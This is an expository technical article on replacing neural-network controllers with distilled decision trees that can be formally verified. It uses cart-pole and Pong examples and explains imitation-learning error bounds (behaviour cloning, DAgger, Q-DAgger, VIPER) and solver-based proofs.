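# Deploying a verified, simpler copy of an AI model instead of the original

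## What is replaced, and what has to be shown

Many modern controllers are neural networks trained to map measurements to actions. They can perform very well, but engineers usually cannot prove that such a network will stay within safe limits in every situation it might meet. One response is to train a much simpler model to imitate the network, prove that the simpler model stays within those limits, and deploy it instead.

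Test results for the original network do not automatically apply to the simpler model that replaces it, nor does a proof about the simpler model automatically apply to the network. Judging whether the swap is sound requires keeping the two models distinct, so the terms must be defined first.

### A pole on a cart

The example here is a standard test problem in control. A pole is hinged on top of a cart, and the controller has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The system's state consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular velocity ω. In the usual benchmark version, a run fails once the pole tilts more than 0.2094 radians (12 degrees) or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The controller earns one point of reward for every step before that.

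A *policy* is a rule that maps the state to an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a small neural network as a policy for keeping the pole upright while moving the cart to the right, and it averaged the maximum of 200 points over 100 runs. That network is the *teacher*. Training another model on a teacher's outputs is *distillation*, and the resulting model is the *copy*, or student. In each round, their algorithm, VIPER, runs the current policy, records the states it reaches, labels each with the teacher's action, and fits a decision tree to the data collected so far. A tree with only three nodes also scored 200.

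Three nodes means one test and two actions. With c for a threshold that training sets, such a policy could be:

```
if ω ≤ c:   push left
otherwise:  push right
```

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly larger tree, with five nodes. The tree first tests the pole's angle and pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014. Otherwise it tests the angular velocity, pushing left if ω ≤ −0.201 and right if not. Anyone can trace the tree by hand for any state. For example, if the pole leans a little to the right (θ = 0.01) but is swinging left quickly (ω = −0.3), the angle test fails, the velocity test succeeds, and the tree pushes left, toward the side where the pole is heading.

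"The pole does not fall" is still too vague to prove. A *specification* states the property precisely. Here it requires that, for every start in which all four numbers lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and for every later step t, |θ_t| ≤ y₀, where y₀ is the largest tilt allowed. Because the property concerns what happens after each push, a proof also needs an *environment model*, the equations f that turn the current state and action into the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). *Verification* is a mathematical proof that the specification holds from every permitted start. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with falsification, which only searches for a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that breaks the specification. If the search finds none, the specification may still be false, whereas an exhaustive check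 either proves the specification or returns a counterexample.

Simplifications can enter at each of these points. Before checking their tree, Bastani and colleagues limited the endless run to ten steps and replaced the true equations with a linear approximation that is accurate for small tilts. Schilling and colleagues point out that a check covering only the instants when the controller acts can miss a violation that begins and ends between two of those instants.

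### Why the network resists proof

Many of the networks people try to verify consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula. Linear programming, a routine and fast technique, can then determine whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same observation about networks with no nonlinear units.

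Exact checking is difficult because a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Good solvers discard most patterns early, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that the computation they need in the worst case still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Exact checking is also NP-hard, so a method that always finished in time polynomial in the network's size would yield a fast method for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

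Verification remains hard even when the network is shallow or narrow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for a single hidden layer with a single output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove it for networks only four units wide. The hard cases also don't depend on delicately chosen weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds random noise to every weight and shows that, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, no exact method is fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

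These are worst-case theorems, and Soltanalian says explicitly that they do not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Results in practice are mixed. At the 2026 edition of the annual competition for verification tools, the benchmark networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A typical task might be to check whether an image classifier's answer can change when one particular image is altered slightly, which covers only inputs close to that image. The competition's organisers still call neural network verification an open problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Nobody can promise in advance that a verifier will finish on a given network and property, but it is too strong to say that networks cannot be verified.

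### What a tree makes easier

If each test in a decision tree compares one number with a threshold, the tree divides the state space into boxes, one per leaf, and assigns a single action to each box. To find out whether the tree ever pushes left in some region, an engineer checks whether the box of any leaf marked "left" overlaps that region. The work is proportional to the number of leaves. A lookup table is even simpler to check, because the engineer can read every row. A short program without loops can be split into branches, much like a tree.

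Bastani and colleagues compared verification times on the video game Pong by computing how far the state can shift before the policy's action changes. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for a decision tree of 769 nodes. For a neural network, Reluplex, then a leading verifier, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states, at coarser precision, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The network was trained separately and was not the tree's teacher, so the timings compare two kinds of model rather than an original and its copy. They also show that verification time for a single network can vary widely from state to state.

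### One step and whole runs

The Pong question is a *single-step property*, meaning that it concerns one input and the output it produces, with no equations of motion. A similar property for the pole is that the controller should push right whenever the pole leans right by more than 0.1 radians and is not swinging back (ω ≥ 0). Infinitely many states fit this description, and two tests in the five-node tree prove that it pushes right in all of them. An angle above 0.1 fails the test θ ≤ −0.014, and an angular velocity of zero or more fails ω ≤ −0.201, so the only leaf remaining is "push right".

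A *closed-loop property* concerns whole runs, in which each action changes what the controller observes next. Two examples are "the pole never falls" and "the cart stays on the track". Proofs about single steps are not enough to establish either. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run. The five-node tree tests only the angle and the angular velocity, so the cart's position has no effect on the pushes. Every push could be a sensible response to the pole while the cart drifts toward the end of the track. Whether that happens depends on the equations of motion, so it cannot be determined from the tree alone.

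A model's simplicity helps less when verifying many steps than when verifying one. In one step, a tree with L leaves may cut a box of states into L pieces that each move differently, and the next step may cut every piece again. After t steps there can be Lᵗ pieces. With two leaves, that is 1,024 pieces after ten steps and more than 10⁶⁰ after 200. Most of these are empty or redundant in practice. Still, Schilling and colleagues proved that for tree policies the closed-loop problem is PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as anything in NP) when the specification has a time limit. Without a limit, it is undecidable even for very simple environments, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

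The problem is no easier for networks. Bournez and colleagues show that, for a four-unit-wide network applied repeatedly, it goes from NP-complete to undecidable as the limit on the number of steps is loosened. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a practical difficulty as well, which is that the direct way to encode a run of T steps puts T copies of the network into one formula. A tree still has an advantage in the closed loop, because its cuts are exact and each piece takes little computation to handle, but being a tree does not by itself show that a proof will be feasible.

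The closed loop also determines which states matter. A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state comes up while that policy is in charge. Bastani and colleagues write it as an average over the T steps of a run,

d^π(s) = (1/T) · Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} d_t^π(s),

where d_t^π(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t under policy π. The teacher and the copy each have their own. A good teacher keeps the pole near upright, so recordings of its runs contain few steep tilts. A copy that makes one poor push may reach a steep tilt, where it had little to imitate, and make a worse push next; theorems on imitation bound how fast such errors can grow. A figure for how well the copy matches the teacher therefore means little until one knows whose states it covers.

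### Performance, fidelity and the specification

People who propose to deploy a copy tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies another. The first is that the copy performs well, meaning that the *performance gap* (the teacher's score minus the copy's when each runs by itself) is small. The second is that the copy agrees with the teacher, meaning that its *fidelity* (the match between their outputs on a stated set of inputs) is high. The third is that the copy meets the specification.

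A toy problem from Bastani and colleagues, with numbers and a specification added, shows this. Positions in a corridor run from −99 to 99, and a run starts at 0. A prize of 300 lies one step down from position −98. A second prize, worth a fraction of a point less, lies at position 99. Position −99 is a dead end, and trying a move that is unavailable at the current position ends the run. The teacher walks left to −98, steps down and collects 300. The specification is that the policy must never enter the left half of the corridor. We consider four possible copies of the teacher.

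| Copy | Agreement with the teacher, over the positions the copy passes | Reward | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 99 of 100 | 0 | No |
| Always goes right | 1 of 100 | Just under 300 | Yes |
| Exact duplicate of the teacher | All | 300 | No |
| Tries to step down at the start | 0 of 1 | 0 | Yes |

The copy that always goes left makes only one mistake, at −98, but loses all the reward because of it. Position −98 is a *critical state*, one in which a wrong action forfeits most of the remaining reward. The copy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but loses almost no reward. The exact duplicate gets the same score as the teacher and commits the same violation. The last copy is perfectly safe but useless, which is a constant risk with safety specifications because doing nothing often satisfies them.

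The gap between performance and specification also appears outside toy corridors. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to distil a neural network into 21 decision trees for the pole-balancing task. Their reward matches the safety limits exactly, because points stop when the pole or the cart leaves the allowed range. Even so, none of the 21 trees passed verification for 200 steps, although three averaged at least 490 points out of 500. The researchers found concrete failing runs for 20 of the trees. One of the three high scorers failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs has about one chance in 8,000 of exposing the fault. All three high scorers pass if the specification covers only the first ten steps, so a claim that a tree is verified needs to state the time span.

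Sometimes the reward leaves out the property altogether. In another experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a teacher and its copy both scored a perfect 200 for keeping the pole up. Neither was stable in the control engineer's sense of settling at the upright position, which the score did not require.

As Schilling and colleagues stress, imitation does not guarantee correctness, so a separate proof must show that the copy meets the specification. The performance figure should likewise come from runs in which the copy chooses the actions. Fidelity matters mostly when someone wants to apply evidence about the teacher to the copy, and the copy that always goes left shows that even 99 per cent fidelity can be a very poor basis for doing so.

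### Other options

Engineers have alternatives to deploying the copy. They can verify the original network if it is small enough, or the property narrow enough, for a solver to finish. They can deploy the original with a monitor, a simpler component that overrides its unsafe actions. They can also build the simple model directly, without a teacher network. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) does this by searching systematically through small decision trees for the best one.

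## Theorems on how a copy's errors grow, with and without querying the teacher

Several theorems bound how much worse a copy can perform than its teacher, given how often the two disagree. The bounds differ widely because they use disagreement rates measured in different states and rest on different assumptions about the task, the copy and the teacher.

### Learning from recordings alone

*Behaviour cloning* trains the copy on recordings of the teacher and asks the teacher nothing further. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. For the pole, a step costs 0 while the pole is up and 1 after it has fallen, so the total cost is the number of points lost. Let e be the copy's error rate on the teacher's states, meaning the average share of steps in the teacher's runs at which the copy would choose a different action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of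 Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that two of them had published a year earlier:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²e.

As long as the copy has chosen the teacher's action at every step, it visits the same states the teacher would have visited, so the recordings are relevant. On average, a teacher's run contains Te states in which the copy would act differently, so the chance that the copy ever leaves the teacher's path is at most Te. After it leaves, the recordings may contain nothing relevant. In the worst case, every step of the run then has a loss of 1, which adds at most T. The expected added loss is therefore at most Te × T = T²e.

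With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the chance of leaving the path is at most 0.2 and the damage is at most 200, so the bound is their product, 40. A copy with 99.9 per cent fidelity on the teacher's recordings may lose up to a fifth of the available points.

Late departures do less damage than early ones, so if the errors are spread evenly over the run, the same argument gives about 20. The figure reaches 40 when all the disagreement is at the first step. Such a copy gets the first action wrong in a fifth of its runs and never recovers, although it matches the teacher in every later state of the recordings. Ross and colleagues cite an imitation problem that reaches this bound exactly, so no general bound in terms of e and T alone can be better. They also cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a model predicts each output from the one before. If the model errs once in a thousand steps when given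 the correct previous output, it can average 17.7 mistakes over 200 steps when it has to rely on its own outputs, compared with the 0.2 that the error rate alone would suggest.

### Letting the copy act and asking the teacher

The weakness of behaviour cloning is that its error rate describes only states in which the copy has not yet gone wrong. *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It works as follows:

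1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the teacher can take some of the actions, because a poor copy wanders into states that a better one would never visit.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
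5. Repeat from step 2 for N rounds and keep the copy that does best on validation data.

In the matching bound, the copy's extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the copy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

The bound follows from comparing a series of mixed runs. The teacher takes every action in the first run. In the second, the copy takes the first action and the teacher takes the rest; in the third, the copy takes the first two, and so on until the copy takes them all. In each new run, the copy takes over one more action, in a state it reached by itself. This adds at most u, and only if the copy disagrees with the teacher there. The T differences therefore add up to at most uTe.

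In the running example, the bound is 0.2 when u = 1, which means the teacher can recover from any single bad push and lose only one point. If the copy can reach a critical state at the start of the run, u can be as high as 200, and the bound is 40 again.

The error rate e is measured on the teacher's states in the first bound and on the copy's own states in the second, so the results of 40 and 0.2 don't show a drop for the same copy. Suppose the copy that gets its first action wrong in a fifth of its runs also disagrees with the teacher at every later step of those runs. Its error rate is 0.001 on the teacher's states and 0.2 on its own, and putting 0.2 into the second bound, with u = 1, gives 40. Querying the teacher helps only by supplying training data for the states the copy reaches, which training can then use to reduce the error rate there.

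For DAgger to do this reliably, its training method must be *no regret*, meaning that its error, averaged over the rounds, approaches the error of the best single copy that one could have picked with hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped in the copy's parameters. Under that assumption, Ross and colleagues prove that at least one copy from the N rounds has an extra cost of at most uTe_N plus a constant, where e_N is the error of the best single copy of the permitted kind, measured over all the states collected.

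With a few runs per round, the proof requires the number of rounds, N, to be of the order of u²T². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 rounds for u = 1 and 1.6 billion for u = 200. In practice, Bastani and colleagues used only 80 rounds of ten runs each to extract their Pong tree.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

The number u describes the worst mistake in the worst state, and one critical state is enough to make it large. Bastani and colleagues replace it with a cost for each state in an algorithm they call *Q-DAgger*. It needs two functions. V_t(s) is the reward the teacher can still expect from state s at step t. Q_t(s, a) is the reward to expect if action a comes next and the teacher acts from then on. The loss of a copy π in state s is the difference that its action makes:

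ℓ_t(s, π) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s, π(s)).

This is zero when the copy agrees with the teacher, and also when it chooses a different action that is just as good. Let ℓ(π) be the average loss over the steps of the copy's own runs. The *performance-difference lemma* then states that

teacher's reward − copy's reward = T · ℓ(π).

This is an equality, and it holds for any copy. On average, Q_t for the copy's action equals the reward at step t plus V_{t+1} of the next state. The loss at step t is therefore V_t of the current state, minus the current reward, minus V_{t+1} of the next state. Summing these terms over a run cancels every V except the first, which is the teacher's total reward from the start. The sum is therefore that total minus the rewards the copy collected.

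A shorter version of the corridor from the first section illustrates the lemma. Let T = 30, so positions run from −9 to 9. The prize below −8 is now worth 30, and the prize at 9 is worth 30 − α, or 29.5 when α = 0.5. The teacher still heads for the larger prize.

| Copy | Disagreements with the teacher on its run | Loss where it disagrees | Sum of losses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 of 10 positions | 30 at −8 | 30 | 0 |
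| Always goes right | 9 of 10 positions | 0 at positions 0 to 7, 0.5 at 8 | 0.5 | 29.5 |

The first eight steps to the right lose no points, because the teacher could still take over, turn round and reach the larger prize within 30 steps. Only the step from 8 to 9 puts that prize out of reach, which loses half a point. Training that only counts disagreements with the teacher would choose the copy that earns nothing.

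Minimising this loss directly is a hard optimisation problem, so Q-DAgger uses a simpler upper estimate. It gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

which is what the worst possible action would cost there, and multiplies the weight by a convex stand-in for disagreement. The theorem for Q-DAgger guarantees that some copy from the N rounds has a performance gap of at most Tε_N plus a term that is constant up to logarithms. Here ε_N is the weighted training error of the best available copy. The factor u has disappeared from the formula because the weights now do its work. Suppose that a copy disagrees with its teacher in one state in a thousand over runs of 200 steps. If the worst action in those states costs one point, the weighted disagreement adds up to 0.2. If those states are all critical and the worst action costs 200, it adds up to 40. The DAgger bound with u = 200 gives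 40 in both cases.

VIPER applies this idea to decision trees. Before each refit in the loop described in the first section, it draws a new training set from the collected data, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees, can then fit the new set without any change to its loss. In expectation, this is the same as a weighted fit to the old set. If the teacher is a network that outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

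The theorem does not cover the tree version. The no-regret property requires a convex loss, which means that averaging two sets of parameters never gives an error above the average of their two errors. Trees cannot be averaged this way. There is no tree halfway between one that tests the pole's angle and one that tests its velocity, and moving a threshold does not change the error until it crosses a data point and flips a decision. As Bastani and colleagues point out, no online learning algorithm has the guarantee that DAgger requires for this kind of loss. VIPER refits a tree to all the data anyway, as a heuristic. CART also picks the tree's tests greedily, one at a time, so the refitted tree may not be the best one for that data. The support for VIPER is therefore experimental. On Pong, its trees were much smaller than those from unweighted DAgger at the same score.

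The weights can also rank copies in the wrong order, as the corridor shows. An unavailable move ends the run there, so the worst action loses all 30 points at every position from −8 to 8, and all 17 positions get the same weight. The weighted disagreement is 30 for the copy that always goes left and 270 for the one that always goes right, but the exact loss correctly ranks the copy that goes right as better. Weighting by the worst action helps when a wrong action does great harm in some states and any action will do in others, which is closer to the case of the pole.

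An earlier algorithm, AggreVaTe, avoids this problem by estimating a separate cost for each action. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, run the current copy until a random moment, try one action, and then hand control to the teacher for the rest of the run to estimate that action's cost. They motivate the method with a car near a cliff. If the teacher would hold the wheel straight once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher becomes very easy to imitate from that point on, so a method that counts only disagreements may learn to drive off the cliff at once.

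### How many recordings are enough

The T²e bound assumes a given error rate and doesn't show how many recordings are needed to make that rate small. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes the number of recordings and the performance gap together, and reaches a much less pessimistic conclusion for discrete actions. Its analysis uses the chance that the copy disagrees with the teacher at least once during a run. This chance is the same whether the copy or the teacher chooses the actions, because their runs coincide until the first disagreement. The performance gap is at most this chance multiplied by R, the total reward at stake.

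The training method they analyse is common in practice. It picks the copy that assigns the highest probability to all the recorded actions taken together, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic loss. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

performance gap ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate copies. The length of the run appears only through R. If each step can earn one point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

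For example, with 1,000 possible thresholds for each of the four measurements, there are about 256 million five-node trees for the pole. With 10,000 recorded runs of 200 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3.7 points out of 200.

This is consistent with the T²e bound, because Te is only an upper estimate of the chance of ever departing. In older analyses, e shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is then multiplied by T to cover a whole run. Foster and colleagues show that this multiplication is unnecessary when the copy uses the same rule at every step, as a tree for the pole does. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with the length of the run when measured as a share of the reward at stake.

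The result also limits what querying the teacher can achieve. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has a gap of the order of T/n, whether or not it can query the teacher. Queries can still help when the copy has a separate rule for each time step, but *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier result that even then they can't remove the quadratic growth in the worst case. Knowing how the environment responds to each action helps more, because it lets Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the growth from T² to T^{3/2}, or from 40,000 to about 2,800 for 200 steps. Engineers who plan a closed-loop proof already need an environment model, so they may as well use it during training.

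If the teacher chooses its actions at random, the gap in Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and with a reward at every step the number of recordings needed can grow with T². The bound also assumes that one of the candidate copies is identical to the teacher. The 3.7 points in the example would hold if the teacher were itself a five-node tree, but then the copy would be unnecessary.

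### When actions are continuous

In the benchmark version of the pole, the controller pushes left or right with a fixed force. Many real controllers choose a force or an angle from a continuous range, and the results so far do not apply to them. A copy that outputs 0.731 when the teacher outputs 0.732 has made a negligible error, but it has not taken the same action. It may never match the teacher exactly, which makes e equal to 1 and T²e useless.

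One could instead measure the distance between the copy's action and the teacher's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small distances can then grow exponentially. A one-dimensional system, adapted from one of theirs, shows how. Let x be the deviation from the desired path, and let each step multiply it by either +1.05 or −1.05 before adding the controller's action. The teacher knows the sign and cancels any deviation. If its recordings contain no deviations, the copy cannot learn the sign from them. A smooth copy responds to a small deviation with roughly k times x, for some fixed k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.05 + k or by −1.05 + k, and whatever k is, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more. After 200 steps, a deviation of 0.001 can grow to more than 17.

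Their main theorem covers systems that look more benign than this one, in which deviations die out by themselves if the controller does nothing. It applies to copies that respond smoothly to the state and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. For such copies, the error during a run can exceed the best achievable error on the teacher's states by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling set by how steep and how sharply curved the copy's response may be. The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings. Both would stay stable if the controller did nothing, but any smooth copy that imitates the teacher well on the recorded states destabilises one of them. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained copies on such a system, the error during runs increased while the validation error on the teacher's data fell.

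This theorem does not apply to a decision tree with one fixed action per leaf, because the tree's output jumps at its thresholds. That does not guarantee that the tree's errors stay small. A second theorem covers every kind of copy, including trees, for systems that are unstable without control. In this theorem, the factor is proportional to 2^T, again up to a ceiling. The proof needs many state variables, at least 48 for runs of 200 steps, so the result does not cover the pole, which has four.

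Both theorems assume that the copy learns from recordings alone, without anyone knowing the system's equations. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with known equations one could consider only copies that keep the system stable, which prevents the exponential growth. They also show that behaviour cloning works when the teacher's recordings spread widely enough around its usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues get this spread by adding noise to the teacher's actions while it runs, so the recordings show how it corrects small deviations. For systems that are stable without control, they prove that it is enough for the copy to choose several actions at a time and carry them out without observing the state in between.

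Engineers can also return to the discrete case by rounding each action to one of a finite set. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the performance lost to rounding then grows polynomially with the length of the run, T. Their bound for randomised policies has one term proportional to T/√n, which shrinks with more recordings, and another proportional to T² times the rounding error, which does not. These results require that the system is stable under the teacher and that the rounded policies change gradually from state to state. Even a rounding error of 0.0001 contributes about 4 points over 200 steps, before constants.

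How actions are rounded also matters. Cao and Xie compare fixed, evenly spaced bins with sets of actions learned from the data. They construct a stable system in which a copy that uses a learned set loses a constant share of the reward, however many recordings there are, even though the set's average rounding error on the teacher's states is tiny. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error for every action, including those that never appear in the teacher's runs. A tree trained to output continuous actions resembles a learned set, because training fits each leaf's value to the recorded states.

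### A copy too simple for its teacher

A copy that is simple enough to verify usually cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, a problem theorists call *misspecification*. The T²e bound, the DAgger bound and the performance-difference lemma still hold, but the error cannot fall below a minimum. If the best tree of the permitted size still disagrees with the network in 2 per cent of the states that DAgger collects, more rounds and more data will not lower that figure. Over 200 steps, the DAgger bound is then 4 points when u = 1. When u = 200 it is 800 points, four times the number available, and so too large to be informative.

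Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, separate this floor from errors caused by too little data or an imperfect search among the candidates. They prove that misspecification alone need not cause quadratic growth. If the environment's behaviour is known, a suitable method finds a copy whose gap is at most proportional to the length of the run times a measure of misfit, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The misfit is the distance between the states and actions the teacher produces and those the best available copy produces. But the method compares every pair of candidates, which would mean about 3 × 10¹⁶ comparisons for the 256 million five-node trees.

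No faster method works for every task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Jia and colleagues about tasks with a binary choice at each of T steps and up to 2^T candidate copies. To come close to the best achievable result, any method needs a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates, even if the teacher reports the exact value of every action in every state, which is more than DAgger requires. The theorem's tasks are artificial and have no structure for a method to exploit, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not establish how hard a particular controller is to copy.

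Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore look for a condition that makes the problem tractable. They compare the best improvement any action could bring in the states the teacher visits with the best improvement the permitted copies can make there. If the shortfall is small, their algorithm avoids quadratic error growth without exponential computation. The copy doesn't have to match the teacher's actions as long as it has something nearly as good available.

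A very capable teacher can be a poor guide for a copy that can't match its skill. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a destination by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safer one. The teacher takes the narrow road safely. No available copy can do that, though some could manage the long road. AggreVaTe estimates the cost of each action assuming the teacher drives from then on, so it steers the copy toward the narrow road, where the copy eventually falls. Q-DAgger's values rest on the same assumption. The performance-difference lemma still gives the right total loss, but it attributes all of it to mistakes on the narrow road and none to the decision to take that road.

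Espinosa-Dice and colleagues make a similar point about training data. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there, so practice from that point is wasted. Their theory supports training on data that covers the states the best achievable copy would visit, which may come from a weaker controller. In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze in which a barrier blocks the teacher's route. They report that the robot does better with data closer to what it can do. An engineer who wants a small tree may do better with a less ambitious teacher that keeps to the safe road.

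There is no settled way to measure misfit. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitation when the environment changes after training, uses the probability that a copy departs from the teacher at least once during a run. It takes the higher of each copy's probabilities in two environments, then uses the lowest result among the available copies. This measure suits tasks in which any departure is dangerous, but it would be far too strict for the corridor. If the only available copies are always going left and always going right, both are certain to depart from the teacher, so the misfit is 1, the maximum, even though one of them loses only half a point.

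### What an answer from the teacher is worth

DAgger queries the teacher on states that the copy has reached, which the teacher may never have encountered in training. For example, a good network rarely lets a pole lean as far as 11 degrees, one degree short of failure, so its answer there is an extrapolation and may be wrong. The theorems define error as disagreement with the teacher, so a copy that reproduces the teacher's wrong answer is not counted as making an error.

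The DAgger bound does depend on the teacher's reliability through u, the damage from one wrong action when the teacher takes over afterwards. In pole balancing, u is small if the teacher can steady a steeply leaning pole. Otherwise, the damage continues to the end of the run, and u approaches the number of steps that remain. The assumption that u = 1 therefore depends on both the teacher's skill in unfamiliar states and how easily the task allows recovery from mistakes.

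Q-DAgger also depends on how accurate the teacher's values are, because its theorem uses the true V and Q, while a trained network supplies estimates fitted to the states in its training data. If the pole will fall whatever the controller does, the true values are the same for all actions, so the weight is zero and VIPER leaves the state out of its training set. If the network wrongly rated one action above the others there, the tree would use some of its few nodes on a state where no action helps. When logarithms of action probabilities replace the values, the weights reflect how strongly the network prefers some actions to others, and that preference can be strong even in states unlike any in its training data.

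An engineer can use AggreVaTe's procedure to check whether the teacher's answers are worth learning from. The engineer starts the teacher in a sample of the states the copy reached and counts how often it recovers. This count also gives a rough idea of u. If the teacher often fails, the engineer can train it further from those states before querying it again.

How hard it is to query the teacher depends on the teacher and on where the copy runs. When the teacher is a network and the copy runs in a simulator, each answer takes one evaluation of the network, and a 200-step run yields 200 answers. AggreVaTe learns the consequences of only one action per run, because the teacher has to act for the remaining steps to show them. Human teachers are slower, and Foster and colleagues note that access to a teacher during training is costly or infeasible in many applications. On physical equipment,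 the unfinished copy's mistakes may be a bigger problem than the queries, because the copy has to act before the teacher can be asked about the states it reaches.

Querying the teacher more doesn't always give a better copy, either. In an experiment with a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that DAgger could do worse than adding noise to the teacher's runs, because the early copies performed so poorly. Moderate noise keeps the recorded states close to the teacher's usual path, where its actions are more likely to be right.

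## Proofs obtained for extracted copies

Showing that a copy meets a specification takes a proof about the copy itself, because bounds on imitation error limit only how much reward the copy can lose. Bastani and colleagues produced several such proofs for decision trees they extracted with VIPER, covering a toy version of Pong, the cart-pole task and Atari Pong.

They argue for deploying the copy because verifying a network is slow, when it is possible at all, whereas existing solvers handle the structure of a decision tree well. A tree can also represent very complicated behaviour, because it can grow as many nodes as the task needs. But trees are hard to train directly, and an established method for training them by trial and error failed even on the pole-balancing task. Earlier work on distillation suggested that networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train,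 not because they can represent behaviour that simpler models cannot. If so, engineers need the network only during training. In all three games the tree scored as well as its teacher, so replacing the network did not appear to reduce performance.

### Toy Pong: a proof about endless play

In the toy game, a ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. A wall replaces the opponent. The controller can move an 8-unit-long paddle left or right along the bottom edge, or leave it where it is. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom edge and misses the paddle. The specification is that this never happens, however long the game lasts.

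No solver can check an endless game step by step, so Bastani and colleagues prove an *invariant*, a condition that play always restores. If the ball starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen, it is in the upper half again within 40 steps. The same result then applies from its new position, so the ball never gets past the paddle. The number 40 comes from assuming that the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, and so needs at most 40 steps to travel the height of the screen twice. Without a minimum speed, the ball could drift down arbitrarily slowly, and no fixed number of steps would be enough.

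They check the invariant with Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The ball travels in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree fixes the paddle's move. The state space therefore divides into pieces, and within each piece a single linear formula gives the next state. Let φ_t be the condition that the state at step t follows from the previous one by the right formula, and let ψ_t be the condition that the ball is in the upper half at step t. The claim is

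(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀) ∧ ψ₀ ⇒ (ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψ₄₀).

Z3 receives the negation of this claim and searches for a start in the upper half, followed by 40 legal steps that never return there. Any solution is a counterexample. If Z3 shows that there is no solution, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many possible starts. The tree that VIPER extracted has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, so 40 steps allow up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 10⁴⁸. Z3 still finished in just under five seconds, because a solver can rule out large groups of impossible sequences at once.

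### A fault that the teacher did not share

The teacher averaged the maximum of 250 steps over 50 games, and the tree also played perfectly in tests. Z3 still found a counterexample in which, from a start close to one edge, the paddle swings back and forth and can let the ball past. Testing on this scale is unlikely to reveal a rare fault, since 50 perfect games rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

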